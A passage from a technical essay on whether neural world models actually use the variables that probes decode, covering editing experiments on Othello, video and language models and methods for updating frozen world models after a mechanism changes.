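Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a more formal definition of use in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They split a network at some layer into f₁, which computes the activations z from the input, and f₂, which computes the output from z. A simple function g, such as a linear probe, maps the activations to M, a simplified description of the world. If g(z) matches the true description, the activations contain a world model. To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function could read it from the raw input, and "emergent" if no such function could read it from the output.

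All of this is still about decodability. The world model is causal if there is also a function φ₂ such that

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

where h picks out some aspect of the output that varies between inputs. The decoded description must therefore be enough to determine that aspect. In the tank network, the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same decoded wiring but different forecasts, so no function of the wiring can give the forecast.

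Their example is a network that an earlier group trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron at one value and positive text when they fixed it at another.

The equation is a stricter test than most editing experiments. If a forecast depended on both the wiring and the button, editing the wiring alone would sometimes change the forecast, but M would have to include both variables to satisfy the equation. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so a network can have a causal world model that describes only the current state.

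### Editing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%.

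To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to the opposite colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also receive information about the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation in the same network. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe could read this with 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes for black and white had failed because a disc's colour also depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two. (The reversed button in an earlier section posed the same problem.)

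The new directions also made editing easier. Across 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.72 errors relative to the altered board, counting both illegal predictions and missing legal moves. The original method reduced this to 0.12, and simply shifting the activations along the new directions reduced it to 0.10. This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, because the predictions changed as the rules of Othello require. Edits also worked for boards that can't occur in legal play, which a table of memorised positions would not explain.

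Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Editing these directions reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. A flipped disc is the effect of an action, so this finding is the closest the Othello work comes to a mechanism. But the rule for flipping never varies, so the probe can read only the rule's result.

The board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network probably has shortcuts for crowded boards. It still uses the board late in the game, where edits left only 0.11 errors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This supports the claim that the board can be decoded but adds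 little evidence that the models use it.

### Simulators of Breakout and Pong

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* compares two simulators that learned Breakout and Pong from images. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. Linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and its position in Pong with 0.97 and 0.98. In Breakout, the same probe on raw pixels scored below zero. Most of the improvement in IRIS comes from the part that converts frames into tokens, where the probe already scored 0.83.

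The reported edits were to activations in only one layer of IRIS, on Breakout. Shifting the activations along the directions for the ball or paddle changed the predicted tokens, and larger shifts caused larger changes (correlation about 0.97). The paper concludes that IRIS uses these directions.

This evidence is much weaker than the Othello result. A larger shift in almost any direction would change a network's output more, and the paper doesn't compare these directions with random ones. The paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions for the same size of shift, so direction matters to some extent. But the paper measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the new position.

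### Motion in video encoders

Video encoders output features instead of moves or frames, so an experimenter has to decide what counts as a change in output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a linear probe on layer 5 of VideoMAE to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. Adding its direction to the activations raised the estimated probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

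However, the probe that supplied the direction also scored the result. Moving activations along a linear probe's weights always changes the probe's score, whatever the network does with those activations. Alam also reports that edits in layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and takes this as evidence that the physics representation is in layer 5 or earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, so edits in later layers could not have changed its score.

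In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a series of probes on one layer of V-JEPA 2, using videos of a simulated ball moving in eight directions. Before training each new probe, they removed the activation directions that the earlier probes had used. They then edited the activations so that all of these probes would output a target direction of 90 degrees, and scored the result with a separate probe trained on other videos.

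The fresh probe's average distance from the target fell from 83 degrees to 12 when the edit used 20 probes, but stayed above 50 degrees when it used one to five. Motion direction is therefore spread across dozens of dimensions, and someone who shifted the activations along only one of them could wrongly conclude that the edit had missed the variable. Because the fresh probe reads the same layer that the researchers edited, the experiment shows how the network stores motion direction but doesn't test whether later layers use it.

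Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches of the video in the layers where motion direction first becomes easy to read. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at detecting impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy on ordinary image classification hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). This is causal evidence that the network needs local attention to compute these motion features.

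Another study of the same encoder, *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, erased the subspace of the activations that encodes motion direction. A probe identified motion direction perfectly by layer 7, and erasing the subspace there had 43 times the effect of erasing random directions. The IRIS experiment lacks this comparison. But the subspace spans 57% of the dimensions, so it probably contains much more than motion direction, and some of the effect may come from losing that other information.

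### An edit that has to last

A change in the next prediction could disappear one step later, so Liu and Chen test a longer series of predictions in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their recurrent model has a state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They edit the state once to change a disc's velocity, then let the model predict 12 steps without new observations. The predictions have to match the simulator's output for a disc that really has the new velocity.

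To find the edit, the researchers compared the model's state before and after it observed a changed velocity in 1,024 training examples, and kept the main directions of these differences. A linear formula then computed the edit from the discs' current motion and the requested change. The edit needed at least four directions to pass the test. When the same procedure was applied to three newly trained models, two passed and the third failed because the edit succeeded on too few of the examples without collisions. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

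Although the formula was fitted only to changes in one component of velocity, it worked for about 90% of requests to change both components of a disc's velocity at once, compared with 97% when the model observed the new velocity directly.

After one step, only 2–3% of the edit's influence remained within the four directions, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions. The four directions therefore aren't a self-contained model of motion, and a probe that read only them over time would miss a change that was still affecting the forecast.

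The researchers also tried to edit positions. The intended edit passed the basic accuracy test in all three models, but so did a random edit and no edit at all, so passing was not evidence that the intended edit worked. Edits aimed at the wrong disc also failed to behave as the controls required.

### When edits at one position fail

Language models can infer a task, such as writing words in capitals, from a few examples in their prompt. The task is a rule that varies between prompts but stays the same within each one, so it is a closer match to a tank's wiring than a ball's position is. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one of eight tasks. A probe on the last token of the final example identified the task with 100% accuracy.

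Replacing the activation at that token with its average from prompts for a different task never made the model switch to that task, whichever of its 28 layers was edited. When the activation was set to zero in layer 14, the model still performed the original task perfectly. On their own, these results might suggest the model doesn't use the information the probe reads.

But replacing the layer 8 activations at all the example answers together did change the task. When the examples showed the model how to repeat words, it capitalized them instead in 94% of tests. Replacing the activations at every token in the examples raised this to 96%, while replacing them only at the example inputs gave 0%. The failure at one position was a false negative, because the other examples contained the same information.

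The successful edit also has limits. Its success rate averaged 16.7% across all 56 task pairs and reached 50% for only seven. Some pairs were unlikely to work because a model can't double a word as it would a number. Noise and random activations never transferred a task. For the best pair, activations from the right task worked 95% of the time in the correct order and still worked 55% of the time when their positions were shuffled.

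Adding a full stop to the capitalised answers reduced transfer between two otherwise identical tasks to zero. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations encode a template for the output, not an abstract task. The probe's perfect score doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because each task in their experiment also had its own typical form of answer.

### Edits outside the usual range

An edit can also mislead by creating activations that the network never produces. In the tank example, z₁ is always +1 or −1. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, z₁ − 3), which is zero for every real tank. If we shift z₁ to 5, the unit outputs 2 and the forecast may change. That change would be a false positive, because the unit has no effect in normal operation.

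Overshooting can also cause a false negative. Suppose a different unit detects pump wiring and is active only when z₁ is between −2 and 0. Moving z₁ from +1 to −1 activates it, but moving z₁ to −5 doesn't. An experimenter who tried only the larger shift would conclude that the network doesn't use information about the wiring.

Swapping avoids extreme values because the network computed each replacement value from a real input. The combination of values may still be new, such as one tank's wiring with another tank's history. Erasing has a similar problem, since setting z₁ to zero describes a tank halfway between a valve and a pump.

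Experimenters can't always stay within familiar combinations either. If operators only press the buttons of valve tanks, nobody can separate the wiring from the press without creating a state that has never occurred. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the causal equation on activations that no input produces, and the impossible Othello boards show that such tests can work. An experimenter can reduce the risk by trying edits of several sizes, starting with the smallest that changes the probe's output. Random edits of the same size then show how much change to expect from any disturbance to the network.

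### Using a variable with the wrong rule

Even a perfect edit only establishes a cause inside the network. The network can use a variable and still be wrong about how that variable affects the environment. Suppose three networks forecast what happens when someone presses the button while holding the valve shut. A valve tank should stay empty and a pump tank should fill:

| How the network treats the wiring | Forecast for a valve tank | Forecast for a pump tank | Does editing the wiring change the forecast? |
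|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | full | full | no |
| Uses it correctly | empty | full | yes |
| Uses it backwards | full | empty | yes |

A probe could read the wiring perfectly from all three. An editing test would separate the network that ignores the wiring from the other two, but it would not reveal that one of those is wrong about every tank. (One of the PokeWorld models had a similar fault, since its forecasts changed with drag in the wrong direction.)

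To detect the error, the experimenter must compare the edited forecast with what the environment does after the corresponding change. The Othello and two-disc experiments make this comparison, but they edit the state of the world under rules that never vary. Cheng and Zhang come closer to editing a mechanism, because they replace one rule with another and check the answers against the new rule, but their rule describes how to complete a prompt, not how an environment responds to an action. A direct test might increase the drag that a PokeWorld model has inferred for an object, then check whether the forecast glide shortens by the right amount.

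### How much should an edit have to prove?

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often describe their findings in language that implies stronger evidence than they have. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of neural networks, and compared the method behind each claim with the causal level that its wording suggests. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. This count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these verbs are just conventions of the field.

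An edit that changes a model's behaviour doesn't by itself identify the mechanism behind that behaviour, though people often infer that it does. Editing one set of components may be sufficient to change the output even if editing others could do the same, and it doesn't show that the components are necessary. In Cheng and Zhang's experiment, the example answers were jointly sufficient to change the task, but disrupting any single one that they tested made no difference.

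Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which edits they allow, and which alternative explanations their evidence can't exclude. For a steering direction, one such explanation is that it mixes several concepts, as the tank probe's direction mixed the wiring with the button press.

Neel Nanda and others replied pragmatically to this kind of demand in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe the reply, researchers should choose test tasks that reflect their ultimate goal and judge methods by the behaviour they produce. An intervention can then be useful without a unique explanation. If shifting the activations makes a plant's forecasts more accurate, the engineers benefit whether the shift changes the represented wiring or something correlated with it.

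Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. An explanation helps predict when it won't, such as when the plant installs a new kind of tank. They also accept that some uses need more precision than others. Steering may require only the right group of dimensions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from the rest.

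The pragmatic position is reasonable when engineers can test an intervention under the conditions in which they will use it. It can't replace an explanation of what an action changes first, because forecasts can be equally useful even when the action's direct target differs, as the tank wirings showed.

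## What happens when the mechanism changes after training?

Suppose a control panel has ten buttons, and a model has correctly learned what each one does. An engineer then rewires one of them. Until the model receives new data, its frozen state is the same whichever button the engineer rewired, and the same as if the engineer had rewired none. No probe can therefore identify the rewired button from that state, just as no probe can tell the three tank wirings apart using presses and gauge readings.

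The frozen state is still useful. Nine of its ten predictions are right, and a trial can expose the wrong one. Pressing each button a few times and comparing the results with the model's predictions gives a short list of buttons whose effects may have changed.

This limit applies to states the model computed before the change. A model with frozen weights can still produce different activations afterwards if its input includes what has happened since. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ε-WM* that TD-MPC2 can't detect a change because it predicts from the current state alone, and only recent transitions reveal the change.

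A model that receives several frames might do better. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen JEPA-style model in a simulated maze after cutting the agent's mass to a fifth or multiplying its damping by 20. The agent reached the goal in 76–82% of episodes, depending on the planner, compared with 83–84% under the original physics. The paper suggests that the model inferred the new physics from its three-frame history. But the planner also replanned after every five actions, which would correct many errors even if the model inferred nothing.

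Relying on earlier observations can also cause errors. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, moved two models from a simulator to a real wheeled robot without adapting them. DreamerV3, which carries information forward from earlier frames, drove off the track on every attempt. A model that used only the current observation could drive, though far from the centre of its lane. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar sequences of observations caused DreamerV3 to fail.

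### Why only part of a model may need to change

Adapting a model is easier if most mechanisms stay the same. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) defines the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis as the claim that a change in the data comes from changes in only some of the causal mechanisms behind it.

Whether a change looks small also depends on how the model describes the world. Suppose operators press a tank's button on half of all days, and the tank is full on 80% of days with a press and 20% of days without one. They then start pressing it on 90% of days. A causal description has one part for how often people press the button and another for how the tank responds, and only the first part changes. A reverse description has one part for how often the tank is full and another for how often people pressed the button given the tank's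 level, and both parts change. The tank is full on 74% of days instead of 50%, and the share of full days with a press rises from 80% to 97%. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a causal model needs only partial adaptation, while a non-causal model must be fine-tuned as a whole.

The same reasoning can apply to new combinations of familiar parts. In *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that has learned separately about opening things and about windows adjusts only the dynamics-related parts of its world model when it first has to open a window.

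Hidden variables can make one change look like several. If two tanks share an unmeasured water main, a drop in the main's pressure makes both fill more slowly, although neither tank's own mechanism has changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes these observed shifts from intrinsic ones, and treats variables that repeatedly seem to shift together as a sign of a hidden cause. Editing only the two tanks' entries might correct the predictions for both without revealing the main.

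### Finding the entries to edit

Zhang and colleagues represent a learner's knowledge as a list of mechanism entries, each with an action, condition, target, value and delay. After a change, an experimenter retests some of the entries, replaces each of them with the result of its retest, and leaves the rest alone. The number of wrong entries is then

(changed entries not retested) + (retested entries with a wrong result).

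The update is therefore exact only if the experimenter retests every changed entry and gets every retest right. It then edits only the changed entries, because a correct retest of an unchanged entry returns its old value. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows why relearning everything is risky. Suppose one of ten entries has changed and each retest has a 5% chance of giving a wrong result. Retesting all ten leaves at least one error 40% of the time, while retesting only the changed entry leaves an error 5% of the time.

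It is hard to know which entries to retest. Suppose s of the n entries have changed, every set of s entries is equally likely to be the changed set, and the experimenter can retest only k entries. Without a diagnostic signal, the chance of retesting every changed entry is the number of ways to choose s entries from k, divided by the number of ways to choose s from n. With three retests and ten entries, this is 0.3 for one change, 3/45 (0.067) for two, and 1/120 for three. A signal that narrows a single change to four equally likely candidates raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.75.

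Prediction errors can provide such a signal. Each time the learner tests an entry, it records a surprise if the outcome contradicts the entry. Noise causes some surprises even for unchanged entries, so what matters is the gap Δ between the surprise rates of changed and unchanged entries. If the learner flags every entry whose rate is above the midpoint, it finds exactly the changed entries with probability at least 1 − δ after

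m ≥ (2/Δ²) ln(n/δ)

samples per entry. With ten entries, a gap of 0.4 and 95% confidence, this gives about 67 samples per entry, or 670 in all. A thousand entries would need only 124 each, but halving the gap to 0.2 raises the requirement for ten entries to 265 each.

These numbers are conservative. If changed entries cause surprises 70% of the time and the others 30%, a normal approximation gives about 35 samples per entry instead of 67. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed must grow with 1/Δ² and the logarithm of n, although their lower limit in the ten-entry example is two samples.

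The learner then has to choose the new value of each flagged entry from a finite list of candidates. If every wrong candidate has an error rate at least 50 percentage points higher than the right one, 41 trials are enough to choose among eight candidates with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only if the right value is on the list, so a learner that considers only different delays can't find out that the button now drains the tank.

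### Causal Core step by step

Causal Core, the method that did best on the small simulated worlds in an earlier section, applies this theory. It stores mechanisms in a table separate from the agent's policy and adds an entry only after the evidence passes several checks:

1. The agent takes an action and a reference action under the same visible condition, and counts how often each outcome follows at each delay. If the tank fills after 9 of 10 presses and 1 of 10 waits, the difference is 0.8. A candidate entry needs a difference above a set threshold.
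2. The target must not be a suspected sensor copy, unless an intervention has separated it from the original.
3. The difference at the chosen delay must exceed that of every competing action and delay by a margin. Otherwise, an agent that pressed the button and waited two steps might record the waiting as the cause.
4. If the action works only some of the time, the agent looks for setup actions that make it work more often, and compares them with a matched control. It records a hidden condition only if the two success rates differ enough and no visible variable explains the difference.
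5. A candidate that passes every check enters the table and replaces any older value for the same action, condition, target and delay.
6. After a change, the agent counts surprises for each entry, retests the entries with high counts, and keeps the others as they are.

Searching for setup actions can save many trials. If a hidden switch is on 5% of the time, an agent that waits for it needs 200 attempts on average to see ten outcomes with the switch on. If setup actions turn the switch on half the time, the agent needs 20. Even so, hidden conditions remained hard to find. In four families of simulated worlds, Causal Core found 12.5% of the mechanisms with hidden conditions after 80 interactions and 62.5% after 160, with no false ones.

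Zhang and colleagues also tested Causal Core in worlds with renamed actions and some changed mechanisms. They used an all-or-nothing score because an average can hide a missed change. If one entry in a hundred changes, a learner that does nothing is still 99% accurate. Causal Core corrected every changed entry and left the rest unchanged. A predictor trained to rank actions scored zero, and its ranking accuracy fell from 0.865 to 0.500. These worlds suit Causal Core because their mechanisms have the same form as the entries in its table.

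In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the interventions. Each run had 100 steps, and the table shows averages over three runs. "Gate" refers to the checks on new entries, and the two planners are search procedures that don't use a language model.

| What chooses the interventions | Gate | Target F1 | False targets | Sensor copies reported as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No | 0.196 | 92.3 | 37.0 |
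| Qwen, prompted to reason causally | No | 0.163 | 82.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen | Context search | 0.678 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Context-search planner | Yes | 0.680 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen | Control planner | 0.727 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Control planner | Yes | 0.697 | 5.7 | 0 |

The prompt about causality didn't help, but the gate removed nearly all the false targets. The planners did about as well without Qwen2.5-7B as with it, so most of the improvement came from the checks rather than the language model's choice of experiments. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might choose better experiments.

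### Reversing one actuator

The most direct test of a frozen world model after a change uses TD-MPC2. Zhang and colleagues applied an action and its opposite from the same saved state, then used a decoder on the frozen model's representation to predict the difference in outcomes. They tested three simulated robots, with three runs each. Before any change, a nonlinear decoder correctly predicted the sign of the largest component of that difference 91.9% of the time.

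They then reversed one actuator, so that a command to push forward pushed backward. For each robot, they collected data from five states per actuator under the new dynamics and compared two updates. The global update trained an unrestricted correction to the decoder's output. The selective update treated each actuator as either normal or reversed, and changed its entry only if the reversed version at least halved the error. The errors in the table are relative to the size of the true responses, so always predicting no response gives an error of 1.

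| Update | Sign accuracy, reversed actuator | Error, random directions | Error, directions without the reversed actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 1.138 | 0.673 |
| Global | 0.694 | 1.548 | 1.460 |
| Selective | 0.948 | 0.630 | 0.673 |

Reversing the actuator flips the sign of every true response, so an unchanged predictor that was right 91.9% of the time should now be right about 8.1% of the time, which is close to the observed score of 0.057. A decoder with no information about the actuator would have scored about 50%, so the very low score is a sign that the frozen model had learned the old mechanism well.

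The global update learned part of the change but made good predictions worse. On directions that didn't involve the reversed actuator, its error rose from 0.673 to 1.460, which is worse than predicting no response. The selective update identified the reversed actuator in all nine runs and left the other predictions unchanged. It worked because the frozen model already contained the right answer for the opposite command, so changing one sign was enough to recover it.

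Zhang and colleagues designed the selective update for reversals, so it only had to choose between two options for each actuator. The global update had to learn an unrestricted correction from the same few states. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the selective update's advantage came from editing one entry and how much came from restricting the correction to a reversal. Zhang and colleagues could have separated these effects by restricting the global update to one sign per actuator, or by allowing the selective method an unrestricted correction for the actuator it had located, but they did neither.

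*SpikeWorld* (Yu, 2026) is another example of how it helps to know the form of the change. The system keeps all its weights frozen and uses prediction errors to choose from a fixed bank of actuator changes. The bank has 15 strengths of shear, in which a command along one axis also produces motion along another, and 16 levels of attenuation, which weakens every command. After four observations, the system starts correcting the actions of a frozen policy.

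In simulated robot tasks with weakened actuators, the average reward was 414.7 without correction and 422.6 with SpikeWorld. A standard linear estimator that needs only 16 bytes of memory reached 434.4, and a correction based on the true change reached 485.5. The fault multiplied every command by 0.4, so the linear estimator already had the right form. Its 95% interval for the improvement was wide (1.2 to 54.2), so its lead over SpikeWorld is uncertain. Yu acknowledges that SpikeWorld can't discover a mechanism outside its bank, such as an actuator that starts responding late.

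### How much of a world model has to change?

Most recent methods for adapting world models freeze some parts of a network and let others change. They don't have a list of mechanisms to edit, so the network's architecture determines how local the update is.

Lanier and colleagues froze the whole world model and trained a small network to correct its predictions. In four simulated tasks, they changed the physics by adding wind or torque or by reversing the actions, then trained the correction on 40,000 recorded steps. The correction still worked well after three million training updates, whereas fine-tuning the dynamics directly eventually led to overfitting. They also reversed the actions of a real robot, which completed laps using a correction trained on 17 minutes of driving data but failed to with any of the other methods.

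The correction can affect any prediction, not just those that depend on the mechanism that changed. Lanier and colleagues say it resists overfitting because it is simple, and suggest that only conceptually simple changes may be learnable from so little data. Reversing every action is one such change. The correction sometimes overfitted too with 10,000 steps instead of 40,000.

A larger update can adapt a model to more kinds of change. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) froze the image encoder but retrained the entire network that predicts how actions change the representation. They tested it on eight changes, including rotated commands, altered contact between objects and delayed actuation. After 500 episodes, the prediction error fell by 83% on average, and the best planning score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they didn't test the updated model on the old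 dynamics, so their results can't rule out the kind of damage that the global update caused in the TD-MPC2 experiment.

AdaJEPA, built by Wang and colleagues, makes a smaller update. It takes one gradient step on a few layers after each new plan and resets to its original weights at the start of every episode. In the maze with altered physics, this raised the success rate by up to 6 percentage points. Resetting the weights protects old knowledge but discards what the model has just learned. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues kept their own model's updates from one episode to the next instead of resetting them, its best score rose from 0.289 to 0.729.

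Data from before the change can also hinder learning afterward. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) monitors a DreamerV3 agent's prediction error for a sudden rise. At each reading, the detector takes the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its recent average, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8, so an error that stays 2.5 standard deviations above average triggers it at the fifth reading. After the alarm, the agent keeps its network but discards most of its old training data.

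When Yang halved the strength of a simulated walker's motors, an agent that discarded old data averaged a return of 467 between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, compared with 173 for an agent that kept everything. An agent that relearned its dynamics from scratch reached 440 but recovered more slowly. Yang told these agents when the change happened instead of relying on the detector, which worked in a separate test with doubled gravity. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that discarded old data had a return of about 716, compared with 900 for the one that kept it, because, according to Yang, much of the old experience was still valid.

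Yang's alarm indicates that the dynamics have changed, but not which mechanism changed. If each of the panel's ten buttons is equally likely to be the rewired one, three retests will include it only 30% of the time. The alarm can help choose which buttons to retest only if it is based on errors for individual mechanisms.

A prediction error may also be due to something temporary, such as a bump. ε-WM keeps its basic prediction networks fixed and corrects their predictions with a fast memory that decays by 20% per step and a slow one that doesn't decay. The fast correction loses almost 90% of its strength after ten steps, so a single bump has little lasting effect, while repeated errors build up in the slow memory. In simulation, this reduced prediction error by 16–34% compared with the best alternative.

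Sometimes engineers already know which part has changed. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) keeps the planner, world model and reward predictor frozen and infers only how a new controller carries out the plans. This avoids searching for the changed part, but it can't correct a change anywhere else.

Most of these experiments measure prediction error or reward. An update can improve both without identifying the changed mechanism, for the same reason that good predictions didn't identify the tank's wiring. The TD-MPC2 test is unusual because it also checks whether the update located the right actuator.

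### Changed delays in a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen's hidden states in a different situation. The prompt contains a record of interventions in the changed environment, so Qwen's activations can reflect the new mechanism. Only the weights and the probe date from before the change.

They trained the probes on 504 questions from 12 families of environments and tested them on six other families. Some test questions used new names, and others concerned delays that had changed. These are the balanced accuracies, along with the share of sensor copies that each method wrongly accepted as direct targets:

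| Method | Original mechanisms | New names | Changed delays | Sensor copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 | 0.611 |
| Qwen's own yes-or-no answer | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Rule that compares paired trials | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
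| The same evidence with a gate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.056 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen's hidden state contains information about the original mechanisms but doesn't support a stable answer when a mechanism changes. The scores are consistent with this conclusion, but a badly trained probe could also have produced them.

On the original mechanisms, some answers could be predicted from the wording of the question alone. When the delays were changed, the baseline that reads only the question got every answer wrong. It had presumably learned which delays were usually correct in the training families, and the change made those answers wrong. Qwen's activations also reflect the wording of the question, so a probe could have learned the same cue.

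Suppose the activations include two numbers, e and c. The first, e, is +1 if the record supports the delay in the question and −1 if it doesn't. The second, c, is +1 if that delay was usually correct in the training families and −1 otherwise. A probe that answers "yes" whenever c + 0.8e is positive is always right when c and e agree. If the delays change so that c and e always disagree, the probe is always wrong, even though e still gives the correct answer.

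The nonlinear probe's score of 0.250 fits this explanation. A probe that found no relevant information should score around 0.5 on a balanced set of questions, and a more flexible probe can fit misleading cues more closely. But the evidence is weak, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many questions involved changed delays. All the scores in that column are multiples of 1/12, so there may have been as few as 12. With 12 questions, random guessing would produce a score of 0.250 or lower about 7% of the time.

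The two methods that scored 1.000 work directly on the intervention record, not Qwen's activations. Their success therefore proves that the prompt contained the answer, but not that Qwen failed to encode it. The gate rejects a candidate target if unrelated interventions also seem to affect it. This helps with sensor copies, which the simple rule accepted 94.4% of the time.

A better experiment would keep Qwen frozen, retrain the probe on families with changed delays, and test it on held-out families. The questions should come in pairs with identical wording. The intervention records in each pair should differ only in the delay, making the answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so a baseline that uses only the question would score exactly 0.5. If the retrained probe scored close to 1, the activations contained the delay and the original probe had learned the wrong cue. If it stayed near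 0.5 at every layer, even with more labels and larger probes, the delay would probably be missing from the activations or very hard to extract. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much a probe can work out from the record without Qwen's training.

Retraining only the readout greatly improved Zhan and colleagues' friction estimates for real videos, as an earlier section described.
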